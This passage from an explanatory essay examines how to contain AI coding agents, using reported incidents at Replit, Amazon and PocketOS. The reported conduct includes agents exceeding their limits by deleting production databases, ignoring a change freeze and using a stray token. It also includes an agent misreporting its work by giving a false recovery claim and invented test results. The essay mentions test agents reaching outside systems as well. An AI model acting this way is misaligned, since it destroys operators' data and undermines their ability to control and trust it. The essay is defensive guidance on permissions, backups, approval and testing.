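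Amazon disputes the cause of an earlier failure, which became public in February 2026. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers of its cloud business use. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed, according to The Decoder's summary. Amazon called the event brief and attributed it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", The Standard reports.

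These accounts are compatible. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the wrong permissions were a dormant fault, and the agent's command activated it. An engineer with the same permissions could have sent the same command, though Amazon's statement doesn't establish whether one would have. The argument came up again in March 2026, when Amazon staff met to discuss further outages. According to press reports cited by Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that reference was gone before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread too far.

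| | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Building an app | Changing a live system | Routine work in staging |
| How it could do the damage | One database for development and customers | Access controls set too loosely | A stray token with the power to delete |
| Recovery | Rollback, by the next day | 13 hours, or "brief" according to Amazon | Data back after two days |

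The two-day figure for PocketOS comes from Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*. In all three cases, the agents used access they already had or could find, without anyone breaking in, and the systems carried out commands that looked properly authorised.

### Why an instruction does not enforce anything

When a user types "make no changes", the instruction becomes part of the model's input and makes a deletion command less likely. If the model produces one anyway, the surrounding software passes it to the database, which checks whether it comes with valid credentials. The database has no access to the conversation and no record of the freeze, so it will execute the command if the credentials are valid. Repeating the instruction in capitals may further reduce the chance that the model produces such a command, but it does not change how the database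 handles one.

Suppose an agent issues a destructive command in one session out of 1,000, and a firm instruction cuts that to one in 100,000. A platform with a million sessions a month would still have about ten deletions. Removing the agent's permission to delete would reduce that to zero, however the model behaves. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes Crane as writing that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Hsu and colleagues want forbidden actions to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy".

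Instructions are still useful because they can express rules that permissions cannot, such as "refund the customer only if the complaint is reasonable". The newest models also break such rules less often than earlier ones did. But an operator who relies on an instruction is relying on the model to follow it, and needs the same evidence for this as for any other part of the model's behaviour.

### What the enforced limits cost

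*Least privilege* limits which systems a mistake can reach. PocketOS's agent needed access to staging, but it could also delete production because it could read a token that allowed it. An engineer who applies the principle must therefore account for every credential an agent can find, including those it isn't supposed to use. The principle is hard to apply because somebody has to predict what access each task will require. If they allow too little, the agent stops and waits for help, and after several such stops an operator will be tempted to grant broad access and leave it in place.

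Separating test systems from live ones limits the damage from mistakes made during experiments. With separate databases, Lemkin's agent would have destroyed only test records. However, some faults appear only with real data. For example, a change that requires every customer record to include a phone number works on an empty test database but fails in production if older records have none. To help catch such faults, Replit lets users try an update on a temporary copy of production. Its agent can also read live data, which helps it find faults, but this means the separation does not keep customers' details private from the agent.

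Limits on spending and speed stop a small problem from growing while nobody is watching. Three and a half days into one project, Lemkin had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he spent over $200 more in a single day. A daily cap would have held the bill down, but it would also have halted the agent mid-task. A limit of 100 deleted records a minute would have spread the deletion of SaaStr's roughly 2,400 records over 24 minutes, long enough for an alarm to reach someone. The limit has to count records, not commands, because one command can delete a whole volume. It would also slow legitimate work, since clearing out a million old records would take about a week.

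Backups limit how much data is permanently lost when an agent deletes it. A company that copies its data every night can lose at most a day's work. PocketOS at first faced losing three months of bookings because its newest backup outside the deleted volume was three months old. Companies therefore need to keep backups where none of the agent's credentials work. Restoring backups also takes time, and PocketOS's systems were down for more than 30 hours. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls undo mechanisms especially critical where no person checks an agent's actions before they take effect. These mechanisms cannot take back an email already sent or a file already leaked.

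Staff also have to practise restoring data. If Lemkin had done so once before the deletion, he would have known that the agent was wrong about the rollback. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. A delay before permanent deletion also helps. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, so a user who discovers the mistake in that time can ask for it back. The drawback is that data somebody meant to delete also stays in storage for those seven days.

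Logs help people notice damage sooner and find its cause. Much of what the public knows about the Replit and PocketOS deletions comes from the agents' messages, which in Lemkin's case included a false statement about recovery and invented test results. A log that the database writes and the agent cannot edit would show which command ran, when, and with whose credentials. Logs take up storage, may contain private data, and are of little use unless a person or program reads them. Even a simple program that counts the customer records every few minutes would detect that they had all disappeared.

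### Asking a person first

Requiring approval lets a person stop an irreversible command before it takes effect. Crane complained that Railway had not even made anyone type "DELETE" to confirm. Such a prompt helps keep people from deleting something by accident, but an agent that can send the command can usually type the word too. The confirmation has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, such as the owner's phone. Hsu and colleagues also require that the approver see the specific resource an action will affect. A tired engineer might accept "delete volume 7f3a" but would probably hesitate at "delete all customer bookings and their backups".

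Frequent requests make approval less effective. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 would be disastrous. The reviewer sees a disastrous request about once every five days, among a thousand that look routine. If only irreversible steps such as deletions and payments need approval, and there are four a day, the reviewer still sees a disastrous request about every five days, but it is now one in 20 requests. As with the sepsis alarm, whether people can keep paying attention to alerts depends partly on the share that matter.

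There is little evidence on how quickly people stop reading an agent's requests. The Princeton researchers call the way people and agents work together "woefully under-theorized and under-measured".

The hospital sepsis alerts and Waymo's remote assistance show that human checks can be overloaded, slow or mistaken, which is some reason for caution. They don't show how many requests a day a software engineer can judge properly, so a company would have to measure that on its own staff.

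### When layers fail together

Every limit on an agent has gaps, so engineers combine several. As with duplicated systems, if two limits each fail to stop 1 bad command in 100 and their failures are independent, both will fail to stop 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. That shared cause occurs 1 time in 1,000, and each barrier also fails for reasons of its own 9 times in 1,000. The chance that both fail is then

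0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 925.

The pair is almost eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if the two barriers failed independently. The table extends this to other shares and to a third barrier of the same quality, assuming that a shared cause disables all of them.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers fail together | Three barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|
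| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

When a tenth of failures have a common cause, the third barrier adds almost no protection. Reducing that share to 1 per cent makes the original two barriers more than five times safer. The share for agents is unknown, and an operator with good barriers will see too few failures to estimate it well, so it makes sense to examine the design for common causes.

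Several of PocketOS's protections could fail together. Crane said that Cursor's safeguards and his company's own project rules "failed simultaneously". If both were text given to the same model, as his remark about system prompts suggests, whatever led the model to disregard one was likely to make it disregard the other. The data and the backups shared a volume, so a single deletion removed both. Hsu and colleagues warn that when staff build many agents from one template, a credential that grants too much access appears in every agent at once.

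A second agent that checks the first may also be a weak safeguard. The Princeton researchers note that one agent's wrong output can become an accepted premise for the next. If the checker reads only the first agent's statement that a database is empty, it may approve the deletion for the same wrong reason. A program that queries the database directly does not depend on that statement. Similarly, storing backups with another provider, under a password that the agent's machine does not hold, makes it less likely that one error will destroy both the database and its backups, but the company must then pay a second provider and protect a second set of credentials.

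### Testing the limits themselves

AI laboratories reported in 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems, partly because the test environments were misconfigured. Similarly, SaaStr overestimated the separation of its databases, PocketOS underestimated the harm a token could do, and Amazon overestimated the protection its access controls gave. Operators need evidence that such limits work, just as they need evidence that the model does.

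An engineer can test a permission check by logging in to a copy of the system with the agent's credentials, attempting a forbidden deletion and confirming that the system refuses it. The engineer should then send the same command from an account that is allowed to delete, because a typing error could also have caused the refusal. A simple permission check gives the same result every time, so one properly designed attempt can show that it blocks a particular way of deleting data. If the deletion is forbidden only by an instruction to the model, even 1,000 sessions without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

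The hard part of testing an agent's limits is listing the ways around them. A test of PocketOS's staging credentials might have passed, because the agent used a different token. Hsu and colleagues recommend adversarial tests of whole sessions, in which testers look for any way past the limits. One success is enough to show that the limits fail, but, as with the Go programs, a search that finds nothing does not prove that they hold.

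Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a claim about an agent's limits fails if a documented control is missing from the running system. Configuration changes can remove a control, so the tests need to run again after any change to the agent's tools, credentials or environment. Approval and recovery also need tests, such as sending a reviewer a harmless deletion request or timing a full restore on a spare machine.

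### Can limits make up for an unreliable model?

People who favor backups over a more reliable model start from the cost of a failure. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and wipes a database in one of them, which costs the company $1 million if the data can't be recovered. Making the agent ten times more reliable reduces the expected annual loss to $100,000. A backup that works 99 times in 100 and turns the loss into a $5,000 interruption reduces it to about $15,000, without changing the model. The company can also test the backup this week, but it can't retrain the model. The same reasoning underlies run-time assurance, in which engineers verify a simple monitor so that they don't have to verify the controller.

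Opponents of strict limits reply that an agent confined tightly enough to be safe cannot do much of the work companies want it for. Deleting and recreating an environment is sometimes the right way to repair a live system, so a ban would block some good repairs, while allowing it leaves the decision to the agent. Managers may also press for wider use before anyone has settled the limits. Amazon set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use of Kiro among its staff, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

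Limits on an agent's actions also don't prevent ordinary mistakes within those limits. For example, a customer-service agent might be allowed to issue refunds of up to $100. If it issues 1,000 a day and 3 per cent are wrong, it can lose $3,000 a day, or more than $1 million a year, without breaking any limit. A daily cap would reduce the loss only by refusing legitimate customers as well. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that certifying that a platform contains its agents does not establish whether any agent's work is good.

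The first position is convincing where software can recognise the dangerous actions and people can undo the rest. This covers much programming work, since an agent can prepare a change on a copy and a person can inspect it before it goes live. It doesn't cover work where the same action is right for one customer and wrong for another, or where the harm is immediate. In those cases, the company needs evidence that the model itself is reliable, or must keep a person in charge of the decision.

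SaaStr suggests a middle way in which agents start with minimal permissions and gain wider ones as they prove reliable. This is sensible, but each stage provides evidence only about the actions allowed at that stage. For example, six months of read-only work gives little indication of how well an agent would choose what to delete. Before allowing deletions, the operator could have the agent propose them for a while, carry none of them out, and count how many an experienced engineer would have refused.
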